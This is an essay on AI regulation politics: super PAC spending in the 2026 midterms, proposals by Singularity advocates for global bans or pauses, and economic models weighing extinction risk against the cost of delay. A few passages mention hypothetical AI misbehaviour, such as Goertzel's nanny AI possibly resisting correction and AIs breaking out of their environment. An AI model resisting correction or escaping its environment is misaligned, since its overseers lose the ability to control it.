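Companies can also accept safety measures while avoiding binding law. On 29 September 2026 they signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders finance opposite sides in elections, but agreement is easier to reach when companies can back out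 without breaking the law.

### What happened in the elections

Bores lost his primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Before the primary, Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major purpose of the networks' heavy spending on one junior seat was "sending a message to other candidates" who were thinking of taking a side on regulation. The spending also made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), which the industry presumably did not want.

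The networks then grew cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The largest amount in those races was about $5 million, which Leading the Future's committees spent backing Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

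These results are limited evidence of how voters feel about AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and a swing of that kind defeats Republicans regardless of who pays for their advertisements. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), so they were more exposed to the swing than if they had split their money evenly. In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either AI network lost. People can also vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence.

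Election wins are also hard to interpret. By July both networks had won nearly every primary they had entered, although they wanted different laws. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that a group can build such a record by giving modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. She reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

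The advertisements often have nothing to do with AI policy. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate, that cost Leading the Future's Republican arm about $372,000. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination, but his voters could not have known from the advertisement that they were helping opponents of strict AI regulation.

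### How a few donors can look like a large public

Four donors gave Leading the Future $75 million, as much as three million people giving $25 each. A legislator who sees the network's advertisements cannot easily tell whether a few large donors or many small ones paid for them, particularly when an affiliate such as Build American AI presents its work as grassroots organising. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites the Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules.

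Citation Needed's figures show that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, all of it against Bores. Concentrating the money on one candidate makes it more frightening to other politicians, who may have kept quiet about AI as a result. If so, fewer of them would propose strict rules, and anyone counting proposals would underestimate how many voters want such rules. This effect is hard to measure because it consists of bills that legislators decided not to write.

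Publicity similarly distorts the picture of enthusiasts, because a magazine like *Fortune* is more likely to cover a billionaire who calls delay murder than a transhumanist who thinks audits sound sensible. Andreessen and Brockman also have commercial reasons to oppose strict rules, whatever they think about the Singularity.

A network with hundreds of thousands of small donors would be strong evidence that hostility to AI regulation is widespread, as would a string of victories in close races after advertisements that openly attacked AI safety laws. A referendum in which voters rejected such a law would be stronger evidence, provided the question was about safety and not about a local building. Showing that Singularity enthusiasts in particular are hostile to regulation would require a good survey in which most of them rejected even audits.

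## Which Singularity advocates have endorsed global regulation or bans

Several well-known people who want a Singularity, or once did, have argued in print for worldwide limits on dangerous technology, including AI. Nearly all of them still hope somebody will eventually build superintelligence. Their proposals range from international inspectors to a two-century delay, and differ in what they would restrict, who would enforce the limits, and what would end them.

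### International inspectors

James Hughes has argued since at least 2001 that governments should regulate dangerous technologies rather than give them up. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) proposed international agencies to oversee genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI, with no set end date. The agencies would inspect laboratories and watch for signs of dangerous work, and countries that broke the rules would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

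Most research would stay legal under Hughes's plan. One of his examples, taken from the Harvard biologist George Church, concerns machines that print DNA. Manufacturers would fit each machine with an electronic locator, program it to refuse dangerous sequences, sell it only to approved laboratories and register it with an international authority. Hughes also wanted authorities to review some kinds of research before publication and companies to pay for safety research through a special tax.

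He rejected moratoria mainly because he thought governments would never adopt them. They had not managed to ban nuclear or biological technology outright because the peaceful uses were too valuable. A country that obeyed a ban would also find it harder to develop defences such as vaccines. He also took into account the people who would die of ageing during a moratorium. He suggested that renouncing technology might be more dangerous over several decades than developing it.

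Hughes's own plan faces some of the same difficulties as a ban. A government that refuses to give up a technology may also refuse to let foreigners into its laboratories, and Hughes described the United States and Russia refusing such access in their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s. He conceded that his agencies might sound as quixotic as a complete ban. He expected AI to be especially hard to inspect, because "the idea of a 'facility' is completely irrelevant" to it. But companies now train the most advanced systems in enormous data centres, so inspection would be easier than he feared. The kind of ban he dismissed would also be easier to enforce.

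### Bostrom on bans and surveillance

Nick Bostrom, who organised the World Transhumanist Association, doubted in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* that anyone could stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He accepted that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do limited harm. But for a nanobot that copies itself in the wild, he wrote, "even a single breach could be terminal". He therefore preferred to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences come before the dangers they protect against.

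The same 2002 paper contains a forceful exception. Bostrom imagined a country that insisted on developing dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation, at a time when nobody could build defences quickly enough. He thought other countries could then be justified in attacking first, because preventing the destruction of humankind would override the usual respect for national sovereignty. The example was hypothetical and did not concern AI, but it shows that Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, accepted that states might have to enforce a limit on technology by war.

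Bostrom returned to the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
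- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would still be about 8,000 people. Laws that punish people afterwards would help little, and a state would have to prevent nearly every attempt. To illustrate what this might require, Bostrom described an ironically named "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings an AI would monitor.

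Bostrom was describing what would stabilise a vulnerable world, though readers sometimes take this as a proposal for global surveillance. He acknowledged that such powers could also make tyranny worse. The hypothesis does not show that AI is one of the fatal technologies, and people can accept it without accepting the same remedies. The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two milder ones: mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance, and trying to deradicalise the few people who would want to use them.

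Bostrom has supplied some of the main arguments for global control of technology, but he has not supported a long ban on superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers what would be best for people alive today. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

### A nanny for two hundred years

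In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a much longer delay. He imagined an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

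Goertzel argued that people cannot stop technology from advancing, that its advance reduces the money and skill needed to do enormous damage, and that human institutions are too slow to keep watch. He doubted that governments could enforce even Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment without a nanny AI, and he thought that if the United States gave up AI, China and Russia would try to take advantage rather than follow. In his view, nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that will stay friendly while it rewrites itself, but a nanny AI that barely changes should be easier. He considered a permanent restriction undesirable, so the nanny AI was meant only to gain time.

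He admitted that installing the nanny would require something like a world government. Either one party would have to impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more than they did in 2011. He also openly disliked the idea. He wanted "the full-on Singularity yesterday" and called the nanny odious, comparing it to government, which he considered odious but necessary. He described the essay as a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms.

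Goertzel's 200-year delay is longer than most campaigners for a ban ask for, but he would impose it by building a superhuman AI and giving it control of the world, which is very close to what those campaigners want to prevent. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises a related objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute. They suggested that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making any superintelligence safe.

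Goertzel had a partial answer, since keeping an AI's goals stable is probably easier if it does not redesign itself, but that doesn't help with choosing the goals. An AI that must avoid whatever most people would oppose has to understand what people want, and if it misunderstands, it may resist correction. Goertzel wanted it to be open to the possibility that it had misread its instructions, but conceded that it might misread that instruction too. He answered only "Oops" when he asked himself what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny took charge.

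In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also considered a nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever. But he has not supported restrictions on recent AI. In 2023 he opposed a pause because he thought chatbots at the time were nowhere near human-level intelligence, and in his 2025 essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* he criticised the case for a ban.

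### The loss of all intelligent life

Some enthusiasts would not regard human extinction as the worst outcome. AI researcher Hugo de Garis distinguishes Terrans, who put humanity's survival first, from Cosmists, who see little to regret if more intelligent and perhaps kinder machines replace us. A Cosmist could oppose a ban even while expecting it to save every human being. But Goertzel pointed out that an accident might destroy all life and intelligence on Earth and leave nothing to replace them. Even a Cosmist would have to count that as a loss.

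Goertzel listed the possible loss of intelligent life among the dangers that a delay might avert. His essay is an early example of a declared Singularity enthusiast arguing that this risk could justify a worldwide restriction. He did not call for governments to ban AI, because he thought they would fail.

Michael Anissimov's writings on the question suggest the opposite view, even though he spent years urging people to reduce existential risk. In *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*, Anissimov (2004) worried that waste heat from tiny robots could warm the planet. Using an estimate that the Earth could absorb about 10<sup>15</sup> watts, he calculated that warming would become a problem at roughly 100 billion kilograms of continuously operating machines. He thought the world could easily exceed that amount without "global restrictions on the creation of nanomachinery".

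Anissimov ended the article by arguing that human intelligence and ethics could not cope with nanotechnology, rather than by calling for international controls. He wrote that only "true superintelligence, nothing less" would work, and expected every other solution to suffer from human error and slowness. He also warned that cheap computing would let designers find a dangerous superintelligence by brute force, without understanding what they had made. He proposed specifying the first superintelligence carefully, not limiting the computers. Seven years later he wrote that governments were "not going to stop us", a line The New Atlantis quoted with alarm. Crediting him with support for a global ban on AI would require a quotation that outweighs these two.

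### Yudkowsky's change of view

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue. Elon Musk was among the most famous signatories, although he had founded a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

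Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, in the *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as developers learned to train more capable systems with less compute.

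Yudkowsky's proposal for enforcement attracted the most attention. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting conflict between nations. He was describing how states would enforce an international agreement, including against countries that had not joined it, and was not calling for attacks by private individuals. The position is still startling, because he had dismissed such bans as impossible in 2008.

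One reason for the change is probably the cost of AI. By 2023 the leading systems needed thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies could make or afford. By then, a modest number of governments might have been able to enforce a ban.

The other reason was that he had lost faith in his alternative, which was to have a single careful team build AGI first. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he gave dozens of reasons to expect the first attempt to kill everyone, and he thought nobody had a workable plan to prevent it. If no team can build AGI safely, helping the most careful team finish first no longer reduces the risk.

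Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They propose putting large collections of AI chips under international monitoring and outlawing research into more powerful AI methods. Soares repeated the call for an international ban in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book.

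Neither man has turned against technology in general. On *Are you anti-technology?*, a page of the book's website, they write that people should be free to take risks with new products. They even approve of London burning coal during industrialisation because it raised the standard of living, although it gave many bystanders lung cancer. They regard AI as different because humanity usually learns from its failures, and a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

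Yudkowsky supports a ban and still seems to qualify as a singularitarian in the broad sense, which does not require wanting superintelligence soon. He has lost the optimism he had in 2000, but he still hopes for the future that a safe superintelligence could bring. He wants the ban to be indefinite rather than permanent, and in *TIME* he guessed that solving the safety problem could easily take thirty years or more.

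### Why Kurzweil did not sign

Ray Kurzweil also declined to sign the 2023 letter, but for nearly the opposite reasons. In a public statement that spring, he called the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical. He thought that companies or countries that agreed to pause might fall far behind those that refused. He also pointed to AI's benefits in medicine, education and clean energy, and believed that people could address the signatories' safety concerns in a more tailored way.

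Kurzweil's first complaint was fair, because the letter gave no measure of power, and a developer could reasonably have wondered whether a smaller but more capable model would count. A limit on training compute would have been more precise. His point about falling behind is weaker against this letter, because its organisers wanted all the key developers to stop together and governments to step in if they didn't. He was in effect predicting that the attempt would fail, and the laboratories did ignore the letter. As for medicine, a six-month delay in training the very largest models would have left most medical AI untouched. Kurzweil also worked for Google, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI, though he had been making similar arguments long before he joined.

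Kurzweil's refusal fits the position he took against Bill Joy. The Foresight Institute's *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* reproduces a passage in which he describes people moving from awe at new technology to dread, and finally to the view that they must manage the risks while realising the benefits. He supports relinquishment "at the right level", by which he has always meant narrow relinquishment.

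Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, can accept an international restriction if it is narrow enough. Hughes recounts that in 2005 Kurzweil and Joy jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they regarded as a recipe for bioterrorism. They wanted scientific organisations to reach international agreements to limit such publications. Kurzweil has declined to endorse similar global restraint on AI. He would presumably say that a pathogen's genome is a specific danger, whereas a powerful AI model has thousands of uses.

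### Limits on computing power

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, has funded MIRI for many years and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In a 2019 interview with Palladium, *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, he explained why computing power might be the thing to control. Evolution produced human intelligence blindly, over what Tallinn puts at a trillion sunsets. With enough computing power, engineers could in principle replay that process, and in far fewer steps because they are much smarter than evolution.

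Computing power can therefore substitute for understanding. Anissimov had the same fear about brute force in 2004, but Tallinn, unlike Anissimov, concluded that governments might need to limit enormous computers if careless developers can succeed by using them. As the title suggests, Tallinn was raising a possibility in 2019, and he wanted AI to share human goals rather than to prevent it from ever existing.

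Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more specific version. He expects transformative technology to make the future vastly brighter than the present, but prefers to speed up defensive and decentralised technologies first, an outlook he calls d/acc to distinguish it from e/acc. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he first recommended liability rules for those who use, deploy and develop AI. If those proved too weak, he wanted the world to have a "soft pause" button that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

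He suggested fitting industrial-scale AI hardware with a small trusted chip that would let it keep running only if three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The same signatures would authorise every machine, so the bodies could not secretly exempt a favoured country or company. For hardware with the chip, this answers the complaint that a pause hurts those who obey it. Existing hardware and machines from uncooperative manufacturers would still need another form of control.

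After such a cut, a training run that now takes three months would take two and a half years if a tenth of the hardware remained and 25 years if a hundredth did, so hardly anyone could start and finish a run of today's size before the pause ended. But Buterin proposes the cut as a contingency plan, so that governments can stop if they must, and does not say that they should stop now. Supporters of an immediate ban would be wrong to count him as an ally without mentioning this difference.

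### Wood's four choices

Unlike Buterin, David Wood wants an agreement to take effect as soon as the major powers can reach one. He remains an enthusiast, and in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* he defends the words "transhumanism" and "singularity" on the grounds that both philosophies carry important positive messages. On his blog, in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), he compared four policies that the world could adopt:

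1. Let many organisations pursue superintelligence, but urge them to be careful.
2. Allow only one organisation in the world to pursue it.
3. Stop everyone from taking specific steps towards it until it is absolutely clear how to make it safe.
4. Stop all significant improvements in AI until it is absolutely clear that they won't lead to it by accident.

Wood rejects the first policy because organisations in a race will cut corners. Some people prefer the second because they expect any pause to fail as computing becomes cheaper, and they would rather have a carefully chosen team build superintelligence before a reckless one does. Wood replies that the carefully chosen team could also lose control of it. He also thinks a pause could last longer than they expect, since limited AIs could help inspectors detect violations and fewer people would want superintelligence once they understood the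 danger.

He therefore chooses the third policy and calls it "Pause ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He explicitly declines to start with the fourth policy, although he has sometimes sounded as if he wanted to stop more than ASI. He argues that countries will not sign unless they still expect AI to bring them better medicine, cheap clean energy and other benefits. He believes "passive" systems below the level of superintelligence could deliver these, and he wants countries that sign to receive a guaranteed share. The agreement would have to include both the United States and China, and its members would stop other countries from breaching it.

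Wood pointed to *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, for the details. It would prohibit AIs that can break out of their environment or improve other AIs at machine speed, and would require licences for training, large-scale computing and some applications. Wood called the plan as good a starting point as any he had seen. If researchers found it hard to predict which systems were dangerous, the members could move to the stricter fourth policy. If the science went well, they could move to the second policy and let a single global body build superintelligence.

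Wood's proposal is one of the most carefully reasoned by a self-described Singularitarian. It still depends on distinguishing passive AI from the dangerous kind, and Wood concedes that abilities can emerge unpredictably. He also promises national leaders that they will not lose any sovereignty that matters to them, which is hard to reconcile with stopping countries that never signed. The promise may be tactically wise, but a government that wanted superintelligence would surely notice the conflict.

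Elsewhere on the dw2 blog, Wood has supported AI regulation and "selective AI pauses" and asked for more funding for research into healthy longevity. He hopes that if other research can defeat ageing, AI developers will have one less reason to hurry. This approach would address Andreessen's complaint about the harm from delay more directly than most supporters of a pause do.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

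The Future of Life Institute's second appeal, in October 2025, was shorter than its first and much more ambitious. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

Both conditions are necessary, so the prohibition would stay if every expert were satisfied but the public still objected. The second condition is therefore about consent as well as safety. The organisers did not say who would measure the consensus, how much support counts as strong, or who would enforce the rule. Someone who expects scientists to agree in ten years can therefore sign, as can someone who believes they never will. This vagueness helped the statement attract a broad group of signatories, but it also makes it harder to tell what law each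 of them would accept.

According to Mindplex, which opposed the statement, more than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson also signed. Most of the famous signers had not been looking forward to a Singularity, so the list as a whole is weak evidence of what enthusiasts think.

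The people behind the statement, including Tallinn and the MIT professor Max Tegmark, are more relevant. Both helped to found the Institute, and Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes how advanced AI could help life flourish throughout the universe. Tegmark defended the prohibition, including both its conditions, against the policy writer Dean Ball in a debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He seems to want a good Singularity and to be willing to wait for it. Legislators have since taken up the idea of a prohibition. In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

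In the table, a pause is a restriction with a time limit, and a conditional ban is one that lasts until people can show that superintelligence is safe. Wood's "Pause ASI" is therefore listed as a conditional ban. Yudkowsky and Soares set no formal test for lifting their ban, but it also counts as conditional because they object to superintelligence on the grounds that nobody knows how to survive it. None of these advocates supports a permanent ban.

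| Type | Advocate | What it would restrict | How long it would last | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Kurzweil, 2005 | Publication of dangerous genomes | No end date | Scientific organisations, through international agreements |
| Regulation | Hughes, 2007 | Dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and AI | No end date | International agencies, with sanctions or military force |
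| Pause | Goertzel, 2011 | Superintelligence and other technologies that threaten the nanny's mission | Up to 200 years | A mildly superhuman AI |
| Pause | Buterin, 2025 | 90 to 99 per cent of the world's computing power, if weaker rules fail | One or two years | International bodies, through chips in the hardware |
| Conditional ban | Yudkowsky, 2023, and with Soares, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Indefinitely, while nobody knows how to build it safely | Governments, by force if necessary |
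| Conditional ban | Wood, 2024 | Specific steps towards superintelligence | Until it is clear how to make it safe | A coalition that includes the United States and China |
| Conditional ban | Tegmark, 2025 | Superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | The statement names nobody |
| Permanent ban | None of these advocates | – | – | – |

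## Whether the loss of intelligent life would justify a global ban

Supporters of a conditional ban on superintelligence, such as David Wood and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagree about details but rely on much the same argument, that the world should ban a technology if the alternative is the loss of intelligent life. Few people would dispute this if the loss were certain. Nobody knows that it is, though, so the argument has to deal in probabilities, and it then needs at least four premises:

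1. Without a global ban, there is a substantial chance that the world will lose its intelligent life.
2. A global ban would make that loss less likely.
3. No milder policy would do as well.
4. The ban's own costs are smaller than the benefit of the lower risk.

The size of the risk and the effect of a ban on it are empirical questions, though they can't be tested by repeated experiment. Whether a milder policy would do as well is partly a moral question, because it might leave slightly more risk but result in fewer deaths in the meantime. Comparing the ban's harms with its benefits is mostly a moral question. Demographers can estimate how many people would die during a delay, but they can't determine how to weigh those deaths against the loss of future generations.

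### The arithmetic

Suppose that a future in which intelligent life survives is worth 1 and a future in which it dies out is worth 0. Let *p* be the risk of losing it without a ban, *q* the risk with a ban, and *c* the share of the future's value that the delay would cost. Without a ban, the expected value of the future is 1 − *p*. With one, it is (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*), because life has to survive and even then the future is worth a little less. The ban is therefore better when

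(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *p*.

If *p* is 10 per cent and *c* is 1 per cent, a ban is worth having only if it cuts the risk below about 9.1 per cent. Cutting the risk to 8 per cent gives 0.92 × 0.99, or 0.911, compared with 0.900 without a ban. Cutting it only to 9.5 per cent gives 0.896, so the ban does more harm than good.

The risk under a ban must include every way of losing intelligent life while the ban is in force, such as a secret AI project or a war over enforcement, and the danger when the ban ends and somebody builds superintelligence. If the ban never ends, *c* is the share of the future's value that only superintelligence could provide. Someone who puts that share at a half should reject even a perfectly effective permanent ban unless *p* is above 50 per cent.

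### Whether a ban would lower the risk

Estimates of *p* are informed guesses. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, cites Bostrom's view that humanity has at least a 25 per cent chance of destroying itself within a century, by any means. For AI alone, one worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control if companies develop it at full speed. Losing control need not mean extinction, and Bostrom now thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. By the arithmetic above, it is enough only if the halt would reduce that chance sufficiently.

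Verdoux, an unusually gloomy transhumanist, doubted that giving up technology would help. He thought that transhumanism's programme would make self-annihilation more likely but that the alternatives would be worse. Like Kurzweil, he expected a ban to drive research underground, and he thought hobbyists would carry it on. He also hoped that people with enhanced minds would be better at managing the risks. His case is weaker for superintelligence, which hobbyists could not build with the equipment they have now. He was also arguing against giving up whole fields of research, whereas most advocates of a ban want to stop only the most powerful AI.

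Another objection is that halting technological progress is also dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if any risky technology already exists, progress can reduce the danger by producing solutions and making societies rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. Their model separates state risk, which builds up while the world stays in a dangerous condition, from transition risk, which comes from taking a new step. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they note that running a dangerous experiment sooner does not change the total transition risk.

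By the same logic, a ban that only postpones superintelligence does not make it any safer, and leaves people exposed to pandemics and nuclear weapons for longer without its help. The ban has to be permanent or give researchers time that they use well. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the benefit of more safety research against the other dangers people face while they wait. If a launch today had a 90 per cent chance of going well and other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, waiting a year would lower the chance of survival by 0.09 percentage points. The wait would be worthwhile if safety research improved the odds of a good launch by more than that, which seems easy to achieve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is also about technology in general, whereas a ban on superintelligence would still let people develop vaccines.

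*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. If some of these recipes are extremely hard to defend against, the only protection may be to suppress the research that leads to them. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up their discovery. He also argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence confers, since even a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult. If he is right, the case for a ban would remain even if superintelligence could be controlled.

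This argument assumes that the leading powers would obey a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's interest once the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. Whether inspectors could catch a state that cheated is a separate question.

### Milder policies

A ban can be better than doing nothing but worse than another policy. Suppose that strict licensing would leave a risk of 8.5 per cent but reduce the future's value by only 0.2 per cent. Licensing would then score 0.913, slightly better than the 0.911 for the ban that cut the risk to 8 per cent.

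In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an alternative of this kind, in which a regulator slows an AI company without stopping it. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 per cent. The regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1 per cent. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator also promises that it will finish at most 12 months late so that a rival cannot overtake. Without extra protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17 months.

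That leaves some of the 30 months for development. The company's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it can later repeat the original development path with a smaller share of its machines and use the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, the risk falls from 75 to 8 per cent. The company's customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services.

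But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. MIRI responds to this uncertainty in its draft treaty by arguing for conservative limits and a halt lasting decades. It concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but warns that this might not be enough. The deadline in Gan's model exists only because of the rival. If all the leading countries agreed to slow down together, they could spend longer on safety without banning anything, so the model supports global coordination more clearly than it supports a ban.

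Governments could also spend more on reducing the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that Americans should be willing to pay about $100,000 each, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP every year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of Jones's scenarios, at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The case for serious precautions therefore does not depend on caring about the distant future, though the case for a long ban may.

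### Counting future people

The strongest version of the claim that delay does little harm comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which first sets out an apparent case against delay. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On these figures, each second of delay in colonising it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian who wants to maximise well-being would therefore seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

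Bostrom concludes the opposite, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the delay only by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the inequality, a delay of 50 years out of a billion makes *c* five millionths of one per cent, so nearly any reduction in risk would justify such a ban.

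This argument helps supporters of a ban less than they might hope, because it makes the ban's effect on risk decisive. If delay does almost no harm, a ban that lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be well worth having, but one that raised it by the same amount would be a disaster. Nobody can predict the effect of a global treaty that precisely. The argument also favours whichever policy is safest, even if that turns out to be licensing rather than a ban.

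The argument also relies on two moral assumptions. One is that creating happy people is good in the same way as benefiting people who already exist, so trillions of people never being born counts as a loss. The other is that well-being matters about equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom says the conclusion can hold under some discounting of the future, but not much. For someone who discounts well-being by just 1 per cent a year, postponing superintelligence for 50 years would reduce the value of life after it by 39 per cent.

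### How much risk growth is worth

Economists usually discount the future, and they can estimate what people will pay to avoid dying. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses both ideas to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore gains 10 per cent of a year's consumption and loses an expected 6 per cent (1 per cent of six years' consumption), so society should continue. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent and society should never start.

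As people get richer, staying alive becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption, and society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Society should then run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4 per cent.

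Jones also models AI as a single gamble that either kills everyone at once or succeeds. The table gives the highest extinction risk, in per cent, that his society should accept. A "singularity" here means that consumption immediately becomes infinite. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
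|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

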